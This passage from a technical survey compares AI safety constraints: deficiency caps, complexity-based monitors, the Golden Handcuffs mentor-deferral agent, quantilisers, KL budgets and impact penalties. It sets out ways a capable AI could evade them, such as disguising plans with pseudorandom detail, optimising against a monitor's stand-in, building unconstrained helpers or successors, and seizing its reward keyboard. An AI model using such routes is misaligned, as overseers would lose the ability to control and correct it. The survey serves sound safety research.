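We can apply a cap of 100 bits to the shared example, where U takes 200 bits to describe and one plan in 2^16 is catastrophic. Every plan has an improbability of 1,000 bits.

The best plan can be described in a little over 200 bits, so its deficiency is at least close to 800 bits and the cap rejects it.

There are 2^984 catastrophic plans, and nearly all of them take about 984 bits or more to describe. If an agent picks one of them at random, the plan's deficiency will almost certainly be about 16 bits or less. The cap allows a deficiency that small, so an agent can comply with it and still cause a catastrophe every time.

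The bound on events shows why. If the catastrophic plans are those that score above some round number, a program can describe the set in a little over 200 bits. An improbability of 16 bits is far too small to make up for this. The result is different if catastrophes are much rarer under P:

| Share of plans that are catastrophic | Guaranteed deficiency, ignoring c | Under a cap of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
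| 2^-16 | None | Nearly all pass |
| 2^-250 | 50 bits | Some may pass |
| 2^-400 | 200 bits | None pass |

To pass the cap, the agent must leave much of the plan to chance. If a deterministic program of 300 bits chooses the plan, the program is itself a description of the plan, so the deficiency is about 700 bits or more, which is too high to pass. An agent that picks at random from the top 2^-90 of plans would nearly always pass, even though this is far stronger selection than a 1% quantiliser's. An agent that picks from much less than the top 2^-300 would always fail.

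The constraint rejects the best plan only if U is simple. Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which would take 112 billion bits to write out at 16 bits per parameter. Specifying a 1,000-bit plan as the one this model scores highest would then take far more bits than writing out the plan itself. The model might have a shorter description, such as an account of how its developers trained it, but that description would have to include the training data unless P already contained it.

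### Plans that look random and outcomes that do not

It also matters whether designers apply the cap to plans or to outcomes. Suppose a lock opens only for one secret code of 1,000 random bits, and under P the code entered is chosen uniformly at random. Entering the right code is a plan with a deficiency of about zero, because the code has no pattern. But the open lock is an outcome with a probability of 2^-1000 and a very short description, so its deficiency is close to 1,000 bits.

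This is a variation on an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, in which a mechanism combines its input with a hidden random string and outputs all zeros if the two are equal. The example marks the limits of Leonid Levin's principle of randomness conservation, under which a process with a short description cannot produce an output much more deficient than its input. The principle does not apply to the lock because any description of the lock has to include the secret code.

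Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related result for chains of causes. A weak anomaly cannot cause a stronger one if the cause contains no information about the mechanism it acts on. This assumption is reasonable for a fault in a factory but poor for an AI that has studied its environment and chosen its plan to suit. A cap on plans alone would therefore miss the cases where the AI knows something that P does not reflect. To catch these cases, designers would have to either cap the deficiency of outcomes, which requires a P over outcomes, or let the program in K also use a description of the environment.

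### References that expect patterns

A deficiency cap can also fail if P gives too much weight to patterned outcomes. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* discusses the universal distribution, which gives each outcome x a weight of 2^-K(x), so simple outcomes are likely by definition. Every outcome's deficiency relative to this distribution is at most a constant, so a cap on deficiency would exclude nothing.

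The Solomonoff predictor that Cohen and colleagues study is closely related, and it weakens a deficiency cap just as it weakens a KL penalty. The cap works best when P describes ordinary behaviour and gives no special weight to elegant plans that nobody has tried, which may not be true of a very capable learned predictor.

### Why no program can certify a low deficiency

No program can calculate K for every input. Bloem, Mota and colleagues (2014), in *A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that K can be approximated from above but not from below. Anyone who finds a program that prints an outcome knows that K is at most that program's length. A longer search may find a shorter program, but the searcher can't generally tell when they have found the shortest one. Trying every shorter program doesn't solve this, because some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell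 which.

*Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) explains the obstacle through Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than thirteen words" seems to define, in ten words, a number that needs at least thirteen. A similar argument applies to certificates. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could certify, without error, that certain strings need more than a million bits to describe. A short routine could run this checker on all strings and print the first one it certified. The routine and the checker together might take 11,000 bits, yet they would describe a string certified to need more than a million.

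A checker cannot certify a complexity much greater than its own length. Deficiency is improbability minus complexity, so an upper bound on an outcome's complexity gives a lower bound on its deficiency. A short program for an outcome therefore proves that the deficiency is high, but for long outcomes no checker of reasonable size can prove that it is low. A monitor based on this measure could veto some of the AI's plans but never confirm that a plan was within the limit.

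The first million binary digits of π look random to an ordinary file compressor, although a short program can print them. An AI could likewise use a pseudorandom generator to fill in the apparently arbitrary details of a plan, so these details would look like noise to the monitor.

### Which language the programs are in

K also depends on the programming language. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the invariance theorem, a standard result, for conditional complexity. For any two universal languages, the values of K(x|y) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x or y. This is because a program in one language can run in the other if it comes with an interpreter, which has a fixed length.

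The constant can be arbitrarily large. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any string, however complex, some universal language gives it a complexity of 1. The treatise describes this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in specially designed languages, and suggests that natural languages will agree within a reasonably small constant.

A safety rule can tolerate such differences less well than a theorem about very long strings can. If every program in a language had to begin with the same 900 bits, the best of the 1,000-bit plans would need over 1,100 bits, its deficiency would fall from about 800 to about −100, and the cap would allow it. Nobody would choose that language by accident, but an ordinary interpreter might easily take thousands of bits, more than the length of the plans in the example. Designers would have to fix the language before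 choosing k and keep the AI from influencing either.

### Computable stand-ins

In practice, a monitor would replace K with something a computer can calculate, which for some distributions is a familiar formula. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if P is a normal distribution, the deficiency of a measurement is at least about 0.72 times the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations, minus a smaller term for the length of the measurement's description. A measurement 12 standard deviations from the mean scores about 104 bits before that subtraction.

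File compression is a more general method. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) compares a string's compressed length with the length expected from its proportions of zeros and ones, and rejects randomness if the gap is too large. An alternating string of 500 zeros and 500 ones has an expected length of 1,000 bits, but a good compressor would need far fewer.

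Ebtekar and colleagues tested compression on a chain of four numbers, each equal to the previous one plus ten random digits after the decimal point. In each run they picked one step and set all but one of its random digits to zero, so that most digits of the number before it reappeared in the number after it. A Lempel-Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated passages, identified the altered step in all 100 runs. Checking each number separately would have found nothing unusual. But this was a toy problem with exactly the kind of pattern the compressor recognises, and the researchers expect harder cases to need much more powerful compressors.

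A language model can serve as the compressor, since a text with probability p under the model takes about −log p bits to encode. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a reference model to estimate how compressible a user's instructions are, to measure how much effort it takes to get harmful information from a chatbot. For a deficiency cap, the compressor would have to be a different model from P, because otherwise the estimated deficiency would always be zero.

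Compression methods can overestimate K by a large amount, but they can't underestimate it by more than the fixed length of the decompressor, because the compressed file and the decompressor together describe the outcome. The estimated deficiency is therefore never much too high, but it may be far too low. This means the monitor's rejections are sound, but it may also approve outcomes that it should reject.

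Bloem and colleagues limit the error by assuming that the data come from a known class of models. The probability that their computable estimate is off by more than k bits then falls exponentially as k grows. This guarantee would suit a monitor that checks ordinary data. It does not cover an AI that chooses its outputs to pass the check, because such an AI is not the kind of random source that the guarantee assumes.

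Optimisation against a stand-in makes this worse. Suppose the AI picks the highest-scoring plan that the monitor accepts, and a program can describe U in 200 bits and the monitor in 300. That rule specifies the plan in a little over 500 bits, so a 1,000-bit plan chosen this way has a true deficiency of nearly 500 bits or more, although the monitor measured it at 100 or less. Any short, deterministic search limited to plans the stand-in accepts will choose one that exceeds the real cap.

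### Restricting the AI to effects that people can follow

A 2025 forum post, *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, uses simplicity differently. It argues that people can only care about things they could, at least in principle, understand or influence fairly easily, because their values developed around such things. It therefore proposes ranking the variables in the world by how easy they are to understand. For example, smooth, slow movement would count as easy, and the behaviour of individual water droplets as hard.

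An AI told to make all cars pink could use paint, but not arrange droplets in the air to create an illusion of pink cars. A robot that earns reward when cameras record it piling up stones could move stones but not hack the cameras, because hacking involves variables that are harder to follow.

This rule constrains how the AI gets its result, whereas a deficiency cap limits how surprising the result is. The rule would forbid some exotic forms of cheating that a deficiency cap might miss. But the AI could do plenty of harm in ways that are easy to follow. For example, the robot could take its stones from somebody's garden wall without touching any obscure variables. According to the post, its definition of easy optimisation is incomplete, and a precise version would not be trivial to write.

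Another related measure, stopping complexity, is the length of the shortest program that determines when to stop reading a sequence. It is relevant to deciding when an agent should defer to a mentor.

### Logical depth relative to human history

Complexity relative to a reference can also be the goal itself. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed an objective for an all-powerful optimiser that was intended to keep it from ending human history. The objective was based on logical depth, a concept from the computer scientist Charles Bennett.

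Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A million ones are shallow, because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million random bits are shallow too, because their shortest program only copies them out. A list of answers to a million hard logic puzzles could be deep, since a short program can specify the puzzles but may take a long time to solve them.

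Let D(u) be the depth of a future universe u, and D(u/h) its depth for a program that has the record of human history, h, as an input. The proposal was to maximise

D(u/h) / D(u)

The author hoped this would favour futures that build on what humanity has already worked out, including its biology, psychology and institutions. Computation unrelated to people would increase the denominator and so count against a future. The author thought the function could prevent the destruction of humanity, even if it did not produce the best possible future.

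Commenters doubted that high-scoring futures would contain people living good lives, or any people at all. One suggested that an AI might overwrite human brains with a program for solving logic puzzles. The author replied that this would raise the depth of the universe as a whole and lower the score. The same commenter then imagined people forced to work as parts of a giant computer. The author thought that a world where everybody made art about the human condition would score higher, but the commenter saw no reason why the two worlds should differ in depth at the level of fundamental physics. Another commenter worried that people might produce more depth when in pain, which would give the AI a reason to torture them.

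A more technical objection came from cryptography. Suppose Alice encrypts a deep message with a long random key. The encrypted text is deep to somebody who has the key, since the simplest way to produce it is to compute the message and encrypt it. Without the key, the text is random noise and therefore shallow. The formula rewards computations that are deep relative to humanity and shallow otherwise, so an AI could fill the universe with computations encrypted using the record of human history as the key, even if no humans were alive to see them.

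One critic also saw no reason to think the function would rank even simple cases correctly, such as a future in which somebody stubs a toe and one in which they do not. Designers could not test it on a weak AI first, because a weak AI following it would not visibly improve anybody's life. The author considered ranking such cases a separate problem, since humanity survives stubbed toes. The critic replied that preserving humanity is harder, because it requires ranking a good future above every alternative that a powerful AI might invent.

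The author revised the formula during the discussion, first adding the depth of human history to the numerator and later considering maximising D(u) − D(u/h), which comes close to reversing the original idea. The author also suggested K(u/h), the complexity of the universe relative to humanity, but random noise would score very well on that. One critic advised the author to be considerably less confident until they had a toy model in which they could prove that the function preserves people's values, or at least somebody's existence. The author agreed that the idea needed a toy model and a proof.

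## Deferring to a mentor when a situation is new

An AI under a KL penalty can behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then use up its whole KL budget. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that instead hands control to a mentor when its situation is new. The mentor can be a person or an AI policy that people already trust. The agent's baseline is what has already happened under the mentors, so it needs no reference distribution. It measures departures from this precedent by complexity.

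### A large loss that never arrives

Like the Solomonoff predictor, the agent weighs every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight at the start. At each step it works out the value of its best option, a discounted average of all the future rewards it expects. Ebtekar and Cohen call the rule that picks this option the optimising policy.

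Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose, so the agent can't be sure that it will never receive a negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from change and a great deal to lose. With L = 999, the agent is equivalent to one that thinks rewards could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 but only receives rewards between 0.999 and 1.

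A mentor takes over in two cases:

- If the predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. The agent then checks the value again.
- At random times, a mentor takes over for a longer session, so that the agent can learn from it. These sessions start less and less often.

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, and otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1. The predicted value is 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or less if p is at least 2/(L + 1). A 0.2% chance of disaster is therefore enough to bring in a mentor when L is 999, as is a two-in-a-million chance when L is a million.

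### How short a rule can pick out this moment

The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at that moment without looking ahead.

A passenger on an unfamiliar bus route needs a rule for when to get off. "Get off at the first stop after the river" is short and works however long the route is. "Get off at the 2,718th stop" also works, but the number takes more bits to write down. "Get off at the last stop before the river" is not a valid rule, because the passenger would have to see the river before knowing which stop was the last. If a stop has no distinguishing features, counting is the only option.

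Likewise, in an agent's history, the moment just after the first earthquake has a low stopping complexity. An ordinary moment usually has a higher one, though never much higher than the number of bits needed to specify how many steps have passed.

*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) proves that a version of this measure equals, up to a constant, the complexity of a program that lists a set of strings containing the history. No string in the set can be the beginning of another, because a stopping rule can halt only once as it reads a history.

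A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt at exactly this moment. The stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more. Moments with a high stopping probability, which count as very new, are therefore rare however long the agent runs. Randomness deficiency, by contrast, compares a complete outcome with P.

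### Why a new event brings in the mentor

Suppose the agent has run the technician's power station for twenty years without an earthquake, with her as its mentor. The proof that she takes over when an earthquake comes has four steps:

1. Take all the programs that have predicted the agent's observations and rewards so far.
2. Make a copy of each that also runs the rule "halt at the first earthquake". The copy makes the same predictions as the original until the rule halts, and then predicts a reward of −L forever.
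3. If the rule and the connecting code take 30 bits, each copy still has at least 2^-30 of its original's weight after twenty years of identical predictions.
4. When the earthquake happens, the agent therefore gives a probability of at least 2^-30 to losing L at every step from then on. If L is about 2.1 billion or more, the predicted value falls to −1 or below and the technician takes over.

Cohen and colleagues used almost the same construction to argue against KL penalties. The copies here predict a terrible loss, though, which makes the agent cautious.

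The agent can't prevent an earthquake, but some new events depend on its own actions. If the cooling pumps have never been switched off, the agent detects the fall in value while it is still considering switching them off. It then chooses another action, or hands over to the technician if every action has a similarly low value.

The technician does not have to stay in charge forever, because the agent gradually regains confidence if nothing goes wrong. A single ordinary reward after the earthquake refutes all the copies that predicted an immediate loss. Copies that predict a later loss, such as one starting 500 steps after the earthquake, remain, but they have less weight because they need extra bits to specify the delay.

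### The safety guarantee

Let E be an event, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether E has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does. C covers the connecting code and is the same for every event.

One choice of L covers every event that is simple enough, including ones nobody has thought of, so designers do not have to list the events they fear. It also covers a complicated catastrophe if some simple event would happen for the first time at the same step. For example, a fraud might be hard to define, but if it requires the agent's first bank transfer, the agent will not make that transfer on its own.

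A mentor might later make a harmless bank transfer, which would set a precedent. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must trigger the event 36 times before the theorem allows the optimising policy to do so.

The main drawback is that L doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If K(E) and C add up to 30 bits, L must be about a billion. If they add up to 1,000 bits, which is plausible for a realistic event and an ordinary programming language, L must be greater than 10^300.

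Under this measure, harmless novelty also counts as a warning sign. "The agent is taking its millionth action" is a very simple event, so with a large enough L, a mentor has to take the millionth action even if nothing unusual is happening.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

An agent this cautious might never discover that a mentor knows a better strategy, and it can't safely experiment to find one itself. Ebtekar and Cohen cite an earlier proof that an agent in a general environment can be sure of eventually learning the best policy only if it tries every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The random mentor sessions let the agent see better strategies without taking these risks, provided the mentors avoid them. The sessions gradually get longer because some strategies take time to pay off.

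The second theorem limits how often the agent has noticeable regret. Regret here means how much less reward the agent can expect than if the best mentor took over from its current situation. Among the first T steps, the expected number with noticeable regret grows hardly faster than T^(2/3), so their expected share tends to zero. The comparison leaves out mentors that the agent almost never selects.

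The theorem compares the agent with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current situation, even if the agent has already damaged its prospects, rather than with a mentor who had been in charge from the start.

Progress may also be very slow. In the theorem, a session starts at step t with probability t^(-1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The table applies these formulas to γ = 0.99, ignoring the times when a mentor takes over for safety.

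| Step | Chance that a session starts | Length in steps | Share of time a mentor is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| One million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

A human mentor would choose most of the actions for the first million steps. Designers could use a faster schedule, but they would need a new proof.

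Takeovers for safety add to this. Their expected number is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This is finite, so the agent eventually stops needing the mentor for safety. But if L = 999, γ = 0.99 and the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the limit is about 69 million steps. With L at a billion, it is about 69 trillion.

With the same figures and a single mentor, the limit on regret is no better than the trivial one until about 10^28 steps. These are worst-case limits, so the agent might learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. A larger L strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens both limits.

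### The earlier pessimistic agent

The closest earlier design is in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent also has a Bayesian model of the world and a mentor, but its caution comes from planning for the worst case. It selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

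To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks for help when the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

The safety proof again uses a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero once E has happened. If β is high enough to keep this copy on the list, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

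1 − (1 − β) / (weight of the copy)

The copy's weight depends on the complexity of both the environment and E. If the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and the copy takes 20 more, keeping the risk below 1% requires leaving out at most about 10^-309 of the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor would help, because the true environment would gain weight as the agent learned.

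The Golden Handcuffs guarantee does not depend on the complexity of the environment, and it holds with certainty rather than high probability. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow several mentors and prove how fast the agent catches up with them, whereas the earlier paper shows only that the agent eventually matches a single mentor. However, the earlier design can work with a limited set of models, such as those a computer can run within a given time. With that limit, it protects only against events that a program can recognise quickly enough, and it is still far too slow for practical use.

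Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that might seize control of its own reward signal. Suppose an operator types in the rewards, and the data fit two models equally well. In one, the reward is whatever number somebody enters at the keyboard, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both would judge the takeover by the second model, under which the takeover earns very little reward. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and say that such reassurances need more rigour.

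### When the mentor takes the last step

Both safety theorems allow a mentor to trigger the event. This matters because the mentor has to act in whatever situation the agent has created, a problem Ebtekar and Cohen say needs further study.

In an example from the 2020 paper, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, however pessimistic their agent is, it will choose heads more than half of the time in the long run. An observer who tests for a slight bias will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin.

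But the observer becoming 99% sure is a simple event that has never happened before, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not be the one to trigger it. The two results are compatible only if the mentor usually makes the choice that convinces the observer. The agent leans towards heads until the evidence is close to the threshold, and the mentor then unintentionally pushes it past the threshold with a coin flip.

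Nothing bad happens in this case, and the agent earns more than its mentor. If the event were more dangerous, a mentor who would never have caused it alone might complete it without realising how close the agent had come to causing it. The technician at the power station only has to know a safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one, but after the agent has made enough changes, there may be no safe action left.

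### Good novelty and practical versions

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If curing a disease would be a simple event that has never happened before, and none of the mentors can do it, the optimising policy won't do it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification could establish that they are safe.

The agent can still improve on its mentors in less dramatic ways. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. This seems reasonable for routine work such as scheduling or maintenance, where gains come from doing familiar things better.

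No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because it weighs all possible programs and no program can decide in every case whether the predicted value has fallen to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, since some researchers attribute their success to their similarity to ideal Bayesian prediction. This is difficult because the trigger depends on very small probabilities. In the earthquake example, the network would have to give a chance of about one in a billion to a disaster it had never seen, and do the same for every other simple event. A network that rounded these chances down to zero might perform just as well in ordinary use but would lose the protection.

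The paper reports no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen say tests are needed to find out whether any value of L makes the agent both safe and useful enough for real tasks. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

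## How the constraints compare under strong optimisation

A capable AI can get around a constraint by finding harmful options that the constraint happens to allow, spreading its optimisation over many small decisions, or building a second AI that is not constrained. Its task may also require something that nobody described by P has ever done, in which case any limit tight enough to be safe also makes the AI useless.

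### Rare events and simple events

MIRI gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without considering that it might cause a crash. Such an AI might do any of the following:

- cause a crash through a trading error, which has a probability of 2^-20 (about one in a million) under P
- make a profit on 400 trades out of 400, when each has an even chance of making money under P
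- commit an elaborate fraud, which has a probability of 2^-400 under P and takes 2,000 bits to define

Suppose the crash and the run of profits each take 50 bits to describe. The table shows the upper bound that each of three limits places on the probability of each event. The KL budget is set to the divergence of a 1% quantiliser, and the last column ignores the constant c in the deficiency bound.

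| Event | 1% quantiliser | KL budget of 6.64 bits | Deficiency cap of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.01% | 38% | No limit |
| 400 profitable trades | About 2^-393 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Elaborate fraud | About 2^-393 | 1.7% | No limit |

The quantiliser's limit depends only on how rare an event is under P. The deficiency cap rules out an event only if its improbability in bits is greater than its description length plus the cap. It rules out the run of profits, whose improbability of 400 bits is greater than its 50-bit description plus the 100-bit cap. It doesn't rule out the crash, which is too likely, or the fraud, which takes too long to describe. A deficiency cap therefore guards against outcomes that are both very improbable and simple to describe, but most of the accidents that worry designers are probably more like the crash.

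An event's probability under P is irrelevant to the Golden Handcuffs agent, which hands control to a mentor when its situation is new. A large enough L stops the agent's optimising policy from triggering any simple event before a mentor does, so it could stop the policy from being the first to cause the crash or the run of profits. Preventing the fraud in the same way would require an L of more than 2^2,000, unless the fraud involved a simpler event that was also new.

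Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if short programs describe all the mentors, then "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event. A single value of L then rules out every such action, including those that would take a long time to describe individually. This would not help much with human mentors, since no short program describes a person.

Impact measures depend on the size of a change, so they can discourage harm that is common under P. If careless people break vases all the time, a quantiliser may break them too, but relative reachability still penalises each broken vase. But a fraud that moves money between accounts might barely change any quantity that an impact measure covers.

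### From a quantiliser to a deficiency cap and back

A quantiliser almost always satisfies a deficiency cap. A sample from P has a deficiency of k bits or more with probability at most 2^-k. A quantiliser can make this event, like any other, at most 1/q times as likely, so

probability of a deficiency of k or more ≤ 2^-k / q

With a cap of 100 bits, a 1% quantiliser breaks the rule in at most about 8 of every 10^29 draws. Even with a cap of 20 bits, the limit is about one in 10,000.

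The reverse is not true. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an agent produces, and suppose a program can calculate it. An efficient code for Q can describe any outcome o, so

K(o|P) ≤ K(Q|P) − log Q(o) + c

If the agent never produces an outcome with a deficiency above k, it follows that

Q(o)/P(o) ≤ 2^(k + K(Q|P) + c)

A deficiency cap is therefore also a density-ratio bound, but the bound becomes looser as the agent's selection rule gets harder to describe. In the model with 1,000-bit plans, describing the proxy utility takes 200 bits. A cap of 100 bits then guarantees only that no plan becomes more than about 2^300 times as likely as under P, whereas a 1% quantiliser makes no plan more than 100 times as likely. This is why the quantiliser's risk of catastrophe in that model is 0.15%, while an agent that meets the deficiency cap can cause a catastrophe every time.

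The first result assumes that the quantiliser uses true randomness. Most software uses a pseudorandom generator, which produces a long sequence of numbers from a short seed. Anyone who has a 128-bit seed and the 200-bit description of U can reproduce the quantiliser's choice. The true deficiency of a 1,000-bit plan chosen this way is about 670 bits, minus the length of the code for the generator and the sampling. Taken literally, a 100-bit cap on deficiency would rule out even a harmless quantiliser on an ordinary computer, although a practical monitor would probably never detect the pattern.

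The critics rely on the same fact when they compare a quantiliser with a perfect optimiser that outputs only a few bits. If a pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of plans, the first 1,000 almost certainly include one from the top 1%, and giving its number takes at most 10 bits.

### Many decisions in a row

Suppose a plan has eight steps. At each step, the AI can act recklessly, which has a probability of 1/4 under P. The plan is catastrophic only if all eight steps are reckless, so one plan in 4^8, or 65,536, is catastrophic under P. Catastrophic plans have a proxy score of 1 and all others have 0.

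| Limit | Highest probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Quantilise whole plans with q = 0.25 | 0.006% |
| Quantilise each step with q = 0.25 | 100% |
| KL budget of 2 bits for the whole plan | 17% |
| KL budget of 2 bits for each step | 100% |

An AI that quantilises each step by its expected final score always chooses the reckless option, because only that option keeps a score of 1 possible. Although each choice is among the top quarter of ordinary behaviour, the sequence of eight choices is not.

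Quantilising each of T steps allows the density ratio to reach q^-T. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, this is 10^10, whereas quantilising once over whole policies limits it to 10. To keep the total ratio below 100 over ten steps, the AI would have to sample from the best 63% of options at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it could discard only the worst 0.5% each time, which would leave very little optimisation per step.

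The growth is slower if each decision causes harm separately. Taylor analysed a series of independent decisions whose harms add up. In that case, the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the expected total under P, however many decisions there are. The factor of q^-T applies when harm depends on a particular combination of steps, as in the example.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, extended quantilisation to environments with a finite number of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In her version, the AI chooses the policy that maximises

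average reward − η · (largest ratio of state frequencies)

The ratio compares how often the AI visits a state with how often the reference policy does, and η sets the strength of the limit. Because the ratio covers the whole run, it does not multiply from step to step. Kosoy also proved that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the method needs an accurate model of the environment, and it covers only harm that depends on which states the AI visits. It would cover the harm in the eight-step example only if each state recorded how many reckless steps the AI had taken.

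The KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so a quantiliser that uses q = 0.1 ten times can accumulate about 33 bits. Designers can avoid this by setting one limit for the whole task, but the AI may then use most of it on a few critical decisions.

Impact penalties also accumulate, in a way that depends on the baseline. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent is penalised again at every step for as long as a difference lasts. If later penalties count as much as earlier ones, a deviation of 0.1 adds up to a penalty of β over ten steps and 100β over 1,000. A value of β that suits a short job may therefore stop the agent from doing anything in a long one.

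Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises slow growth less than fast growth, because it divides each step's change in attainable utility by what the agent could already achieve. If one action makes all the attainable utilities ten times as high as doing nothing would, the penalty is 9β. If each action instead raises them by 1%, the agent needs about 231 actions for the same gain, but the penalty is only 0.01β per action, or 2.3β in total.

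A deficiency cap has to cover the whole history. A single profitable trade at even odds is unremarkable, so an AI with a separate cap for each trade could win 1,000 times in a row. But a fixed cap on the whole history would force the AI to perform worse the longer it worked. A cap of 100 bits allows a success rate of about 68% over 1,000 trades but only about 52% over 100,000.

The Golden Handcuffs guarantee does not weaken over time, because the value of L needed for an event does not depend on how many steps have passed. Gradual changes can also count as new events. For example, if an agent slowly accumulates money, a mentor may have to take the step that first brings the balance above one million, but might see nothing wrong with doing so.

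### Letting a person judge each step

Kosoy has also proposed a way to quantilise repeatedly without letting the AI pursue a distant goal of its own. P is the user's behaviour over a short period. At the end of each period, the user estimates the chance of eventual success, and the AI uses this estimate as its score. In chess, the AI would look for a short series of moves that leads to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Kosoy expects this AI to play much better than the user, though not as well as an unrestricted chess program.

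A critic argued that repeated quantilisation would still let a clever AI achieve its own goals. For example, an AI with an overwhelming preference for turning off the stars could choose steps that all looked ordinary to people but led towards that result. Kosoy replied that this misunderstands the method, because the AI scores each short plan by the user's evaluation at the end of the period, not by its own long-term forecast. The critic accepted this but noted that the method then relies heavily on the user's estimates.

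In the eight-step example, catastrophe stays as unlikely as under P if the user sees no advantage in a reckless step, because the AI then has no reason to favour it. But if the user consistently mistakes recklessness for progress, the AI chooses the reckless step every time, as before.

The AI might also reach a situation where something has corrupted the user's judgement. If this happens with probability ε per period under the user's own behaviour, quantilisation raises that probability to at most ε/q. If ε is one in a million and q is 0.1, the total risk over 1,000 periods is at most 1%. This calculation assumes that ε stays that low in every situation the AI creates, which is hard to guarantee once the user is in unfamiliar situations.

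### Helpers outside the constraint

An AI could comply with a limit on its own behaviour by building another AI to do the work. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong studied how this affects impact penalties. In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The designers measure impact with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. The robot can also assemble a helper, or subagent, from nearby parts.

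With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is always zero when the robot does nothing. The robot therefore programs the helper to wait for two turns and then pursue the robot's goal. Because of the delay, the helper cannot interfere with the robot's route to the red button, so building it does not change the attainable utility and incurs no penalty. The robot then stands still forever while the helper acts without restriction.

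The penalty is harder to avoid with the ordinary inaction baseline. Suppose the designers penalise the robot only for gaining power, which here means getting closer to the red button than it was at the start. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one, so the robot would have to take a long detour. A helper can take the short route, because the penalty depends on how quickly the robot itself could get the red button pressed. This works only if the robot gives up some control over the helper. If the robot could shout "go south!" and the helper would obey, the helper's position would count towards the robot's power.

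A penalty for losing power is more robust. If the robot has to give the helper its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button and receives a penalty. It can avoid this by building a helper that obeys orders, but such a helper does not let it escape the constraint. Armstrong's results depend on both the baseline and what designers penalise:

| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction baseline | Ordinary inaction baseline |
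|---|---|---|
| Changes in a list of facts about the world | A helper avoids it | A helper does not avoid it |
| Losses in what the agent can do | A helper avoids it | A helper does not avoid it |
| Gains in what the agent can do | A helper avoids it | A helper mostly avoids it |

Naiff and Goel write that helpers make no difference to a penalty based on a list of facts about the world, but this is true only in the right-hand column. They also note that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything. Protection against losing power may not prevent large changes to the world, since a very powerful agent could make them while keeping all its options open.

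AUP penalises both gains and losses. Armstrong thinks an agent could still avoid both penalties, just as someone can carry little cash but keep a bank card. In an extreme version, a helper built around the original agent promises to obey the agent's orders in circumstances that will never occur. The agent might not need a helper. In the grid example, it could disable its own ability to turn while walking, then go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

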